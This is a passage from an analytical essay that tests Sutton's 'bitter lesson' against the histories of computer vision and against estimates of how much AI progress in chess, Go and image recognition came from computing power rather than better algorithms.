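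Whether the earlier work was a waste depends on which work Sutton means. His case is strongest against the expert systems of the 1970s, which left few of their rules behind. But Price blames the way these systems combined knowledge more than the knowledge itself. Their modules made final decisions one after another, so errors accumulated. If each of seven modules is right 90% of the time, the whole system is right only 0.9⁷, or about 48%, of the time. She argues that HMMs did better because they could delay decisions until more evidence was available. Nobody seems to have tested this by rebuilding the old systems, but Harpy's success suggested the same thing.

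The charge is much harder to justify against the people who added phonetic detail to HMMs. When Google began testing deep networks, its voice input already used their methods to transcribe users' searches, messages and emails. Google then used its existing HMM recogniser to label about 5,870 hours of speech, and trained its deep network on the labelled speech.

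## From hand-designed to learned features in computer vision

Sutton's account of computer vision is the shortest of his four histories and the least accurate in its details. He is right about the main change: after 2012, neural networks that learned their own features quickly replaced SIFT and other hand-designed features for recognising objects in photographs. But SIFT, which he lists among the early methods, appeared ten years after researchers first trained convolutional networks by backpropagation (the standard way of working out how to adjust each weight in a network). It was still a standard tool for building 3D models from photographs in 2019, when Sutton wrote that it had been discarded. The networks of 2019 also relied on more human design than the convolution and invariances he mentions.

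### Vision before SIFT

An edge is a place in an image where the brightness changes sharply. In his 1963 doctoral thesis at MIT, Lawrence Roberts showed how a program could use the edges in a photograph to work out the shape and position of solid objects, if it already had 3D models of them. Researchers kept improving edge detectors for decades. John Canny designed the best-known one, published in 1986, to find the real edges, place them accurately and report each only once.

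The computer vision bibliography VisionBib, in its section *11.5 Generalized Cylinders, Medial Axis Descriptions*, traces generalized cylinders to a 1971 paper by Thomas Binford. *Structured Descriptions of Complex Curved Objects for Recognition and Visual Memory* (Nevatia, 1974) defined such a shape by its axis, which is a curve in space, and the cross-sections along it. A vase, for example, has a straight axis and circular cross-sections that widen and narrow. Nevatia's program divided a complicated object into such parts and described how they were connected. It used distances measured with a laser, so it did not have to find the parts in an ordinary photograph, which is much harder.

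Sutton's list is accurate but leaves out learning, which is older than any method on it. In *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*, the historian Hansen Hsu (2025) describes the Perceptron Mark I, an electronic neural network that Frank Rosenblatt introduced in 1958 to recognise images such as letters. Statistical classifiers were common in the 1950s and 1960s for tasks like reading characters and sorting cells under a microscope. AI researchers had largely rejected neural networks by the early 1970s because nobody had a good way to train more than one layer of weights.

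Backpropagation solved that problem in the 1980s. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used it to train a convolutional network to read handwritten digits from US postcodes. The network had 9,760 adjustable weights, took three days to train and misread about 5% of the test digits. It used the same basic method that won in 2012, so the field did not simply move from human knowledge to learning. The method existed for more than 20 years before it worked on ordinary photographs, partly because computers weren't powerful enough, as Sutton would expect.

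### How SIFT describes an image

SIFT stands for "scale-invariant feature transform". Lowe (1999), in *Object Recognition from Local Scale-Invariant Features*, introduced it because earlier features, such as line segments and groups of edges, did not turn up often or reliably enough to recognise objects in cluttered scenes. SIFT describes many small patches of an image in a way that changes little when the object moves, turns or comes closer. Lowe (2004), in *Distinctive Image Features from Scale-Invariant Keypoints*, sets out four stages:

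1. The program blurs the image by different amounts and subtracts each blurred copy from the next. It looks for points where the difference is larger, or smaller, than at all 26 neighbouring points in position and blur.
2. It discards points that are likely to be unstable.
3. It gives each remaining point an orientation, based on the main direction in which brightness changes around it.
4. It describes the patch by how strongly the brightness changes in each of eight directions, relative to that orientation, in each square of a 4 × 4 grid. This gives 4 × 4 × 8 = 128 numbers.

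If $I$ is the image, $G$ a bell-shaped blurring filter of width $\sigma$, and $*$ stands for convolution, the difference in the first stage is

$$D(x,y,\sigma) = \big(G(x,y,k\sigma) - G(x,y,\sigma)\big) * I(x,y).$$

It is largest where the image has a spot about the same size as the blur. A spot that looks twice as large in another photograph gives the same result at twice the blur, so the program can find it in both.

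Using directions makes the description less sensitive to changes in lighting. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100, the one below it 70 and the one to its right 60. The differences are 30 and 40, so the strength of the change is $\sqrt{30^2 + 40^2} = 50$. If brighter light raises every value by 20%, the strength rises to 60 but the direction stays the same.

Lowe tested the 1999 version on 20 images by changing their contrast and brightness, rotating, shrinking and stretching them, and adding noise. With all these changes combined, the program still found 78.6% of the points at the right place and scale. Three matching points can be enough to identify an object, so the program can identify objects that are partly hidden.

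Sutton is right to treat SIFT as human knowledge. Lowe chose the filters, the grid and the eight directions, and he modelled the blurring of local detail on cells in the visual cortex of mammals. But SIFT is also built from convolution and invariances, the terms Sutton uses to describe the networks that replaced it. It has more built-in invariance than they do, because an ordinary convolutional network does not automatically recognise a rotated or enlarged object. The main difference is that training, rather than a designer, sets the networks' filters.

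### Learned classifiers on hand-designed features

Sutton omits a period between SIFT and deep learning in which people designed the features and a program learned how to use them. Paul Viola and Michael Jones's face detector (2001) is an early example. Each of its features is the total brightness of one rectangle minus that of its neighbours, so it can capture, for example, that eyes are usually darker than cheeks. A small window contains more than 180,000 such features. A learning algorithm selected about 6,000 of them and arranged them in 38 stages, so that the detector could reject most windows after checking only a few features. It processed 15 small images a second on an ordinary computer.

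In 2005, Navneet Dalal and Bill Triggs used histograms of oriented gradients (HOG) to find pedestrians in images. Like SIFT, HOG counts the directions of brightness changes, but it covers the whole image window with a regular grid. HOG describes a 64 × 128 pixel window with 3,780 numbers, and training on pictures with and without pedestrians sets a weight for each number.

The deformable part models of Pedro Felzenszwalb and colleagues (2008) added moving parts. One filter, applied to HOG features, responds to the whole object, and others respond to parts such as a bicycle's wheels. A part may be away from its usual position at a cost:

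$$\text{score} = F_0 + \sum_i \max_p \big(F_i(p) - d_i(p)\big).$$

$F_0$ is the match for the whole object, $F_i(p)$ is the match for part $i$ at position $p$, and $d_i(p)$ is the penalty for finding it there. If a wheel matches with a score of 2 in its usual place and 3 slightly to the left, where the penalty is 0.5, the program uses the second position and adds 2.5 to the total score. The idea that objects consist of connected parts goes back to generalized cylinders, but here the program learned what the parts looked like. People only had to draw a box around each bicycle in the training pictures.

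Fisher vectors, which Florent Perronnin and colleagues improved in 2010, summarise all the SIFT features in an image. The program first fits a set of bell curves to features from many images, then records how the features in a new image differ from each curve in average and spread. With 256 curves and 64 numbers per feature, the summary has 2 × 256 × 64 = 32,768 numbers, which a learned classifier then weights.

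This history supports Sutton's claim about the general direction, because learning replaced more hand design with each decade. It fits his fourth observation less well, because the "opposing approach" that won in 2012 competed against systems that also learned from labelled images. It differed from them by learning the features too.

### The ImageNet results

ImageNet is a collection of more than 14 million images that people sorted into over 20,000 categories. From 2010 its creators ran an annual contest on 1,000 of these categories, with about 1.2 million training images. A program could make five guesses for each test image, because a picture labelled "strawberry" might also contain an apple. Its error rate was the share of images for which all five guesses were wrong. These are the winning results, from the organisers' *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) and, for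 2015, the textbook *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026):

| Year | Winner | Main method | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | NEC | SIFT and other hand-designed features, learned classifier | 28.2% |
| 2011 | Xerox | Fisher vectors, learned classifier | 25.8% |
| 2012 | AlexNet | Convolutional network | 16.4% |
| 2013 | Clarifai | Average of several convolutional networks | 11.7% |
| 2014 | GoogLeNet | Deeper convolutional network | 6.7% |
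| 2015 | ResNet | Much deeper convolutional network | 3.57% |

A trained person gets about 5% wrong. Many accounts give AlexNet's error as 15.3%, but that entry used extra training images.

The second-best team in 2012 used Fisher vectors and had an error rate of 26.2%, slightly worse than the previous year's winner. This is the clearest sign of a plateau in any of Sutton's four histories. But the comparison covers only two years, and the organisers replaced 90 categories with dog breeds in 2012, which probably made the test harder. Most teams then stopped trying to improve hand-designed features, so nobody knows how much further they could have gone.

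AlexNet also won the contest to locate an object as well as name it, with an error rate of 34.2% against 50.0% for the runner-up, a team from Oxford. The Oxford team used a deformable part model to find the object, while AlexNet's builders simply trained a network to predict the corners of a box. AlexNet's method of locating objects was weaker, according to the organisers, but its learned features were better and more than compensated. This result fits Sutton's argument very well.

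Hand-designed features lasted slightly longer in detection, where a program has to find every object in a picture. The 2013 winner, from the University of Amsterdam, used hand-designed colour descriptors to score possible objects and a convolutional network to adjust the scores. By 2014 almost every team in the contest used convolutional networks, and detection accuracy had nearly doubled.

Vision researchers changed their methods quickly once they saw AlexNet's results. Hansen Hsu reports that veteran researchers were unconvinced when Alex Krizhevsky presented AlexNet at a conference in October 2012, but the vast majority of the following year's contest entries used deep convolutional networks. Sutton's description of researchers as slow to learn the lesson fits the two decades before AlexNet better than the years after it.

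### What AlexNet owed to data, hardware and design

Hansen Hsu attributes AlexNet's success to combining deep networks, large datasets and graphics processors (GPUs). Sutton credits computation, and GPUs were necessary. AlexNet had 60 million weights, about 6,000 times as many as LeCun's network of 1989. But the hardware was not massive by the standards of 2012. Krizhevsky, then a graduate student, trained the network on two graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house, and each full training run took less than a week.

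The data was at least as unusual. Fei-Fei Li began the ImageNet project in 2006, against conventional wisdom, and paid workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk to label the images. The collection she finished in 2009 was several orders of magnitude larger than any earlier one. DanNet, a convolutional network from Jürgen Schmidhuber's laboratory in Switzerland, also ran on GPUs and won four image-recognition contests in 2011, a year before AlexNet. Those contests used smaller datasets, and the results did not change the field. Sutton does not mention ImageNet, although its labels fit the introduction's definition of human examples.

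The network's design also mattered. Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton (2012), in *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, used units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. In a test on a smaller dataset, a network with these units learned six times as fast as one with traditional S-shaped curves. They also used dropout, which randomly switches off half the units in some layers during training so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them. Krizhevsky spent about a year adjusting the settings and retraining the network. None of this was knowledge about what objects look like, so it does not contradict Sutton, but he gives little idea in his essay of how much human work a general method can require.

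AlexNet's first layer learned filters that responded to edges at various angles and to patches of colour. Researchers had been right that edges are useful for vision, but they no longer had to program the edge detectors, because training on photographs produced them. This makes AlexNet a good example of the kind of system Sutton wants, one that can "discover like we can".

### What "only convolution" leaves out

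AlexNet's builders supplied more knowledge through data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images. They cut random 224 × 224 pixel squares from 256 × 256 images and mirrored half of them, which gives 32 × 32 × 2 = 2,048 versions of each image. They wrote that the network overfitted badly without this. Mirroring trains the network to recognize a dog whether it faces left or right. It would harm a program that reads text, where a mirrored "b" looks like a "d", so someone has to know which changes are safe.

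Sutton's phrase "certain kinds of invariances" may cover data augmentation, if he meant it that broadly, but it does not cover normalisation, which keeps the numbers inside a network within a useful range, or the shortcuts past groups of layers that made it possible to train ResNet. Sutton was therefore wrong to write "only", but both techniques also work for speech and Go, and neither adds much human knowledge of vision.

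Object detectors are a more serious exception. In March 2019 most leading detectors started from anchors, which are boxes of preset sizes and shapes at regular positions in the image. Faster R-CNN, a widely used design, had nine at each position. The network scored each box and adjusted its edges. Since several boxes usually ended up around the same object, a hand-written rule then kept the highest-scoring one and deleted others that overlapped it too much. In a crowd, this rule could delete a correct box when two people stood close together.

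In 2020, Nicolas Carion and colleagues at Facebook removed the anchors and the deletion rule. Their detector, DETR, learned to output a set of objects directly. It matched the overall accuracy of a well-tuned Faster R-CNN, doing better on large objects and worse on small ones, but needed much longer training. Sutton's description of vision was therefore wrong for detection when he wrote it, but the field was moving in the direction he described.

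### Brooks's objection about convolution

Brooks knew the older methods from experience. VisionBib's *13.6.2 ACRONYM and SUCCESSOR Papers* lists a 1980 paper on geometric models that he wrote with Binford, who originated generalized cylinders, and Lowe, who later invented SIFT. His first objection to Sutton's essay is that people designed convolutional networks to handle objects appearing anywhere in a picture. He writes that making a network learn to do this itself would be "pedantic to the extreme" and would increase the computation needed for learning by many orders of magnitude.

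AlexNet's first layer applies the same 96 filters, each with 11 × 11 × 3 = 363 weights, at 55 × 55 positions, so it has 34,848 weights. With separate filters at every position, it would need about 105 million, and if every unit were connected to the whole image, about 44 billion. A network without shared filters would also need training images with a cat in each part of the picture to recognise one there.

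Brooks also argues more broadly that deep learning shifts human work to other tasks. People design the network, choose how to train it and label the images, and he calls it "sleight of hand" to count this as success without human knowledge. He adds that convolutional networks make errors because they lack some human abilities. One network classified a stop sign with pieces of tape on it as a speed-limit sign. He thinks no person would make this error, because people see the sign as red under almost any light.

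The best reply to Brooks is that convolution is far more general than SIFT, since it is useful for sound and Go boards as well as photographs. SIFT specifies which patterns to measure and how. A network designer can use convolution without knowing what distinguishes a cat from a dog, and the network can learn nearly everything else from the training data. This answers the charge that nothing has changed since SIFT, but Brooks is still right that convolution is human knowledge.

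The first reader to comment on Brooks's post agreed with both Sutton and Brooks. The reader thought SIFT and HOG showed that machines learn large sets of filters better than people can design them. But the reader also thought people still need to build knowledge into the structure of networks, and should do so in a way that rules out wrong solutions without ruling out right ones. Convolution does this well, but anchors do it less well because their deletion rule can remove correct answers.

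### Networks without convolution

The year after Sutton's essay, Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google showed in *An Image Is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020) that image networks could work with little convolution. Their vision transformer cuts an image of 224 × 224 pixels into 196 square patches and turns each into a list of numbers. It then uses attention, the same operation as in recent speech recognisers, to update each patch's numbers with information from all the others. The design doesn't specify which patches are neighbours, so the network has to learn this from the data.

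This freedom meant the network needed more data. Vision transformers trained on ImageNet's 1.3 million images were a few percentage points less accurate than convolutional networks of similar size. The largest vision transformer was trained on 303 million images from a private Google collection and then trained further on ImageNet, and its top prediction was correct 88.55% of the time. A leading convolutional network trained on the same collection scored 87.54% and used about four times as much computation.

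These results closely match Sutton's second and third observations, with convolution as the human knowledge. Convolution helped when data was scarce but was no longer an advantage when data was plentiful. The results are also partial evidence against Brooks's estimate of the cost. They are only partial because a vision transformer applies the same weights to every patch, and so keeps some of the built-in structure he was defending.

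In 2020, Hugo Touvron and colleagues at Facebook trained a vision transformer on ImageNet alone and reached 83.1% accuracy, where Dosovitskiy and colleagues had reached 77.9% with nearly the same network. Most of the gain came from better training settings and much stronger data augmentation, such as blending two images or erasing part of one. Through this augmentation, researchers put back some of the knowledge they had removed from the network's structure.

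Later comparisons also weakened the case that convolution had become a handicap. In 2022 Zhuang Liu and colleagues updated an ordinary ResNet with newer training methods and design choices, many of them borrowed from transformers. Better training alone raised its accuracy from 76.1% to 78.8%, and the final design, ConvNeXt, matched or slightly beat the leading transformers of similar size. In *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale* (2023), Samuel Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind used much more computation to train convolutional networks on about four billion images. The best reached 90.4% on ImageNet, and the networks performed about as well as published vision transformers trained with similar amounts of computation.

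Convolution therefore seems to have become optional but not harmful, at least up to the scale tested. This supports the first half of Sutton's third observation, that the benefit of built-in knowledge runs out, but not the second half, that such knowledge goes on to inhibit progress. Transformers probably looked better early on partly because they were compared with older convolutional networks that nobody had yet updated.

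Nielsen had argued that the best image networks still used ideas specific to images, and that attempts with fully generic networks seemed like stunts. That has been less true since 2021, when Ilya Tolstikhin and colleagues at Google built a network without attention or ordinary convolution. It came within a percentage point of the best vision transformer trained on the same images. But like the transformer, it cut the image into square patches and treated them all alike.

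### SIFT in 3D reconstruction

Recognition is only one use of SIFT. Lowe also proposed it for working out 3D structure from several photographs, and there it lasted much longer. A reconstruction program finds the same physical point, such as the corner of a window, in many photographs. It then searches for the camera positions $P_i$ and the 3D points $X_j$ that best explain where each point appears:

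$$\min_{P,X} \sum_{i,j} \big\lVert x_{ij} - \pi(P_i, X_j) \big\rVert^2 .$$

Here $x_{ij}$ is the position of point $j$ in photograph $i$, and $\pi$ uses the laws of perspective to calculate where it should appear. The sum covers only the points the program found in each photograph. SIFT matches points between photographs, and the remaining steps use geometry.

COLMAP, a free program that Johannes Schönberger and Jan-Michael Frahm introduced in 2016, became a standard tool for this task and used SIFT by default. In 2017, Schönberger and colleagues compared hand-designed features with learned ones and found that the best hand-designed ones still did as well or better in reconstruction. *Image Matching across Wide Baselines* (2020), by Yuhe Jin and colleagues, came out a year after Sutton's essay and showed that classical methods with the right settings could still beat learned methods that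 were thought to be better. Sutton's statement that "all this is discarded" was therefore false for a large part of computer vision when he wrote it.

Even newer learning-based methods relied on SIFT. Neural radiance fields (2020) and Gaussian splatting (2023) both learn to show a scene from new viewpoints, but they first need the camera positions. For photographs of real scenes, the original papers used positions computed by COLMAP, which by default uses SIFT to find matching points between images.

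Learned methods have since caught up. DUSt3R (2023) and VGGT (2025) are networks that predict the 3D position of the point behind each pixel in a set of photographs, without matching SIFT features. VGGT also predicts the camera positions, and it can process some scenes in less than a second. According to *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* (2026), a post from a Brown University laboratory, such networks were trained on 8 to 20 million pairs of images and 3D points.

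Some of those 3D points came from datasets that researchers had built with COLMAP, so SIFT helped train its own replacements, much as Stockfish's hand-written evaluation trained its first neural network. Sutton's statement is much closer to the truth in 2026 than it was in 2019. It is still too strong, because people who run the older reconstruction programs still use SIFT, including as a first step for Gaussian splatting.

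Computer-vision researchers now disagree about whether 3D is the kind of human idea that Sutton warns against building in. He includes space in his list of such ideas. Vincent Sitzmann has argued that 3D is a hand-crafted representation and that systems trained directly to perceive and act may not need it. *The flavor of the bittersweet lesson for computer vision* replies that 3D is a measurable physical property of the world, unlike a grammar that linguists invented. On this view, a 3D scan is raw data, like a photograph.

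The reply makes a good case for training on 3D data, but it doesn't show that a system should have to represent the world in 3D internally. The post also suggests that systems may learn more from each 3D example, since some 3D generators learn from fewer than a million objects while image generators need billions of pictures. But these systems do different jobs, and the post acknowledges that nobody has properly measured the effect. It also acknowledges that DUSt3R and VGGT benefited from earlier training on ordinary images.

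### Twenty years of conference abstracts

Yousefi and Collins (2024), in *Learning the Bitter Lesson*, tried to measure how far vision researchers had followed Sutton's advice. They took a random sample of about 200 papers a year from CVPR, a leading computer-vision conference, for 2005 to 2024. Three language models read each title and abstract and gave the paper five scores from 0 to 10:

- learning over engineering;
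- search over hand-made rules;
- ability to improve with more computation;
- generality;
- reliance on fundamental principles rather than imitation of human thought.

The scores for learning and computation rose over the two decades, most steeply between 2015 and 2020, which matches the other evidence about when the field changed. The score for search did not rise similarly. This suggests that vision, unlike chess and Go, supports only the learning half of Sutton's "search and learning".

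Yousefi and Collins also compared the total score with each paper's citation count. In most years the score explained less than 5% of the variation in citations. The link was strongest in 2015, when the score explained 17% of the variation and each extra point out of 50 was associated with about 15% more citations. In 2021 there was no link. Even a strong link would show only that high-scoring papers were popular, not that their methods worked better.

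The scoring has larger problems. The instructions described the bitter lesson to the models and listed deep learning as an example of what deserved a high score, so the rise partly reflects how often abstracts mentioned deep learning. The instructions also counted gradient descent, the procedure that trains nearly all neural networks, as a form of search. If the models had applied that definition consistently, the search score should have risen along with deep learning. The models' scores for fundamental principles hardly agreed with one another, and Yousefi and Collins had no human experts check the ratings.

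## How much of the progress came from computing power

Sutton's advice depends on the claim that the gains came mainly from computation rather than human knowledge. The available estimates attribute roughly half of the progress in chess, in Go, and in image recognition since 2012 to computing power. There seems to be no estimate for speech recognition. The existing estimates are uncertain because some of the best ideas help only on powerful machines, which makes it hard to separate the effect of ideas from the effect of computing power. AlphaZero is an extreme case, since the fastest computer of 1997 would have needed about 300 years to train it.

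### Ways to divide the credit

The most direct test runs an old program and a new one on both an old computer and a new one. Suppose the four combinations have these ratings:

| | Old computer | New computer |
|---|---|---|
| Old program | 2,000 | 2,400 |
| New program | 2,200 | 2,900 |

The total gain is 900 points. Hardware adds 400 of them (44%) if the computer changes first and 700 (78%) if the program changes first. The new program gains 300 points more from the new computer than the old program does, and there is no rule for crediting those points to hardware or software. *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, a 2021 post that proposes this test for chess, notes that the measured rate of software progress depends on the hardware used.

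Old software is often hard to run, so other researchers collect results from many programs and fit a line:

$$\text{performance} = a + b\,\log_{10}(\text{computing power}).$$

The fit shows how much performance rises with each tenfold increase in computing power, and how closely the two are correlated. But ideas also accumulate over time, so some of the gains that appear to come from computing power may have come from better programs.

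### Computing power and ratings in chess and Go

Thompson, Ge and Manso fitted such lines for five fields in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022). They measured computing power in positions searched per second for chess programs from 1957 to 2019, and in arithmetic operations per second for Go programs since 1990. A tenfold increase in computing power was associated with 242 more Elo points in chess and 246 in Go. Computing power explained 88% of the variation in chess ratings and 49% in Go ratings. In weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration, the figure was between 73% and 94%, though the protein result is based on five data points.

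These percentages don't measure how much of the progress computing power caused. Chess programs gained an average of 37.6 points a year while their search speed grew by 38% a year, or tenfold about every seven years. Those two trends alone imply a gain of roughly 270 points per tenfold increase in speed, close to the fitted 242. Two quantities that both rise steadily would produce a similar line even if neither affected the other.

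Thompson and colleagues checked for this by comparing changes in rating with changes in computing power. The link remained but was much weaker, with changes in computing power explaining 3% of the variation in chess and 24% in Go. They point out that this test is strict, because programmers may need time to make use of new hardware. Their evidence that computation causes improvement comes mainly from experiments within each field, in which the same program does better when given more time. Those experiments don't show how much of the historical gain came from computation.

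Positions per second is also an awkward measure of computing power, because it puts AlphaZero far below Deep Blue and leaves out the computation used to train AlphaZero.

In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, Grace (2013) estimated how much progress came from faster hardware and attributed the rest to software. Tests of Go programs suggested that each doubling of computation added around 100 rating points in the middle of the range and less at higher levels. Grace concluded that hardware accounted for about half the progress in both chess and Go, but called the chess estimates very noisy. Across the fields she studied, software gains were 50% to 100% as large as hardware gains, so hardware accounted for between half and two thirds of the total. Her review ended before AlphaGo, so it doesn't show how much hardware contributed to the result Sutton had in mind.

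### Modern chess programs on old computers

Hippke (2020), in *Measuring hardware overhang*, estimated that Stockfish 8, the 2016 program with a hand-written evaluation, would have reached Kasparov's level on a 1994 home computer. *A closer look at chess scalings (into the past)* (2021) repeated the estimate with measured Stockfish speeds on old processors and moved the date to 1997. Home computers running the programs of their time reached that level only around 2006, so better software was worth about nine years of hardware progress.

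To get these figures, Hippke had Stockfish play against itself with half the thinking time, then halved the time again, and so on. The results show how much the value of computation depends on the starting point:

| Positions searched per move | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 17.5 million | 3302 |
| 1.1 million | 3205 |
| 137,000 | 2977 |
| 68,000 | 2802 |
| 34,000 | 2716 |
| 4,300 | 1903 |

Cutting the search from 17.5 million positions to 1.1 million, a factor of 16, lowered the rating by only 97 points, while cutting it from 34,000 to 4,300, a factor of eight, lowered it by 813. A single average, such as 242 points per tenfold increase, therefore understates the gain for slow machines and overstates it for fast ones.

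Kasparov's rating of about 2850 falls between the rows for 68,000 and 137,000 positions. Deep Blue examined 126 million positions a second, or about 23 billion in a three-minute move, which is more than 100,000 times as many. Rating lists for programs don't match human ratings exactly, so the comparison is rough, but no plausible correction would close the gap. Deep Blue needed its 480 chips partly because nobody in 1997 knew how to write a program as good as Stockfish 8.

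Running an old program on new hardware is harder. Hippke tried Rebel 6, a program from the 1990s, against a current version of Stockfish. Rebel lost all 1,000 games, which shows that it was worse but not by how much. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (2021) therefore compares two programs closer in strength, Stockfish 3 from 2013 and Stockfish 13 from 2021. Stockfish 3 needed 32 times as much computation to match Stockfish 13. Good home processors became about eight times faster over those years, and eight times as much computation raised Stockfish 3's rating by 189 points. The gap between the versions was 379 points on an independent list and 631 in the Stockfish team's own tests, so Hippke credited computation with 30% to 50% of the progress.

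That range looks too high. Both gaps come from tests on equal hardware, so they measure only software. Adding the 189 points from faster processors to each gap gives a total of 568 or 820 points, of which hardware supplied 33% or 23%. Counted in doublings, hardware contributed three (a factor of eight) and software five (a factor of 32), so hardware's share is similar, at 38%. All the games were fast, and longer ones might give different results.

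A defender of Sutton can reply that this method counts Stockfish 13's neural network and heavily tested search rules as software, although both depend a lot on computation done before the game began.

### Training image recognisers with less computation

Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, measured how much computation neural networks needed to reach a fixed level of performance. They trained a series of published networks until each matched AlexNet's accuracy, which meant including the correct answer among five guesses for 79.1% of ImageNet images. By 2019 the best network needed 44 times less computation than AlexNet had in 2012. It made 22 times fewer passes through the training images and did half as much arithmetic on each pass. Over the same seven years, Moore's law would have made hardware about 11 times more efficient.

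The exact factor depends on arbitrary choices. AlexNet reached nearly its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 passes through the images, and if its builders had stopped there, the gain would have been 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown think their method underestimates the value of ideas, because it measures only the progress made after somebody first achieves a result. It leaves out AlexNet's own advance, which was to do what no earlier program could do with a practical amount of computing.

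Between 2012 and 2018, the computation used in the largest AI training runs grew about 300,000-fold, while efficiency grew 25-fold. Hernandez and Brown multiply these to get a 7.5-million-fold increase in "effective" computation. On a logarithmic scale, raw computation accounts for 80% of that increase. But Moore's law alone would have increased computation only about eightfold in those six years. Most of the rest came from spending more money and running more chips at once. This matters for Sutton's argument because he attributes the growth in computation to its falling cost.

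The 80% doesn't apply to vision, because the largest runs were not image recognisers. For ImageNet, Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress* finds that better algorithms contributed about as much as additional computation. More than three quarters of that algorithmic progress was better use of computation, and the rest was better use of data.

### Ideas that pay off only at scale

All these methods become unreliable if an idea helps more on a bigger machine. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues tested this with language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025). An earlier study had estimated that algorithms made training 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues removed individual improvements from a small modern network and measured how much more computation it then needed. Most of the improvements reduced the computation needed by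 less than a factor of two, and all of them together, including the change to a new type of network, reduced it by a factor of about eight.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained networks of different sizes, using both LSTMs, an older type that reads text one word at a time, and transformers, a newer type that uses attention. The transformers needed 7.9 times less computation than the LSTMs to reach a fairly easy level of accuracy, and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending this trend to the training budgets of 2023 implies that even early transformers had a 352-fold advantage. In total, the researchers could account for a 3,360-fold gain in efficiency. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move to transformers and a better balance between the size of a network and the amount of text it learns from.

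The researchers extrapolate far beyond their experiments, in which the largest transformer had 29 million weights. They warn that better settings might have helped the LSTMs, and they ran no experiments on the choice of training data, which others think has recently been the main source of progress. Still, the result is good support for Sutton. If most of the gain from a new idea appears only with much more computation, the growth of computation is a large part of why the idea mattered.

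It also undermines the usual accounting. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025), for example, attributes 56% of the time that newer language models saved on office tasks to more training computation and the remaining 44% to algorithms. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme model in which such a division would mislead. If $T$ is training computation and $A$ the quality of algorithms, capability is

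$$C = T \times \min(A, T),$$

so algorithms help only up to the level that computation can exploit. Suppose algorithms are always ahead and $T$ rises from 10 to 100. Capability rises from 100 to 10,000. Somebody who assumed that $C = A \times T$ would credit computation with a factor of ten and algorithms with another ten, although without more computation there would have been no gain at all.

The opposite mistake is also possible, because more computation does little for a method that can't use it, as Stockfish's flattening curve shows. Nobody has enough data to determine how common either situation is. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which compares recent models across many tests, includes too few suitable models to check whether algorithmic gains depend on scale.

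### Could AlphaZero have beaten Deep Blue in 1997?

Nielsen's guess that Deep Blue would have trounced a 1997 version of AlphaZero can be checked with arithmetic. AlphaZero's 5,000 chips generated training games for nine hours, or 162 million chip-seconds in total. For each move the program searched 800 positions in 40 milliseconds, which is 20,000 a second. If each chip ran one search at a time, AlphaZero evaluated

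$$1.62 \times 10^{8} \times 20{,}000 \approx 3.2 \times 10^{12}$$

positions. The number of games gives a way to check this. Dividing 3.2 trillion by 44 million games and 800 positions a move leaves about 92 moves a game, or 46 by each side, which is a normal length for chess.

Silver and colleagues kept the network design of AlphaGo Zero. If they used the smaller of its two versions, each position passed through about 40 convolutions with 256 filters each. One convolution takes about 38 million multiplications (3 × 3 × 256 × 256 × 64). Forty convolutions, with the matching additions, take about 3 billion operations per position. The whole training run therefore took about $10^{22}$ operations. Adjusting the network's weights added less than 1%.

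Even a large company's supercomputer in the late 1990s was far too slow to train AlphaZero. Thompson and colleagues report that ExxonMobil's could do about 79 billion operations a second in 1998. At that rate, the training would have taken 4,000 years. ASCI Red at Sandia National Laboratories, the fastest computer in the world in 1997, could do slightly more than a trillion operations a second and would have needed about 300 years. Both training times assume that the machine runs at full speed throughout.

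AlphaZero would not have needed its full strength to beat Deep Blue, but even a tenth of its training would have taken ASCI Red 30 years, and a hundredth would have taken three years. A smaller network and the techniques that later made KataGo efficient might have cut the training time to a practical length. But in 1997 nobody had those techniques, Monte Carlo tree search, or a way to train such deep networks.

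Playing would have been much less of a problem than training. At 3 billion operations a position, ExxonMobil's machine could have evaluated about 4,700 positions in three minutes, nearly six times as many as AlphaZero searched for each move in training. Hippke estimates that Leela Chess Zero, with a network trained on modern hardware, would play at a rating of about 3000 on a 200 MHz Pentium, a home processor of the time. Such a network might well have beaten Deep Blue on 1997 hardware.

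The programs that learned chess in those years also support Nielsen. NeuroChess usually lost to a conventional program. KnightCap, which Baxter and colleagues described in 2000, started from piece values that people had set by hand and reached human master level, well below Kasparov. Nielsen's guess is therefore almost certainly right for any team that had to do its own training in 1997. The same arithmetic supports the defense of Sutton that grandmasters' knowledge substituted for computing power nobody yet had.

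### The share in each history

| Case | Estimated share of computing power | What the estimate leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | About half up to 2013 (Grace); a quarter to two fifths for Stockfish from 2013 to 2021 | Computation used for training and testing |
| Go | About half up to 2013 (Grace) | AlphaGo and its successors |
| Speech recognition | None | – |
| Computer vision | About half for ImageNet (Epoch AI) | The change from hand-designed to learned features |

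Only partial measurements exist for Go after 2013. Redesigning AlphaGo Zero's network added about 1,200 Elo points with the same training games, and Hernandez and Brown calculate that AlphaZero needed one-eighth as much computation to match AlphaGo Zero. Neither figure shows how much of the gain since 2013 would have been possible on older hardware.

For speech, Grace found error rates and studies of training data but nothing that isolates the effect of hardware. In two of those studies, the error rate fell by about the same amount each time the training data grew by a fixed factor. Processing more speech requires faster computers, so data and computation rose together, and we can't separate their effects from these records. One could train a recogniser like SPHINX on today's data and hardware and compare it with a modern one, but nobody seems to have done so. Gundlach and colleagues cite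 a related result, that transformers gain more than LSTMs from extra computation when modelling speech sounds.

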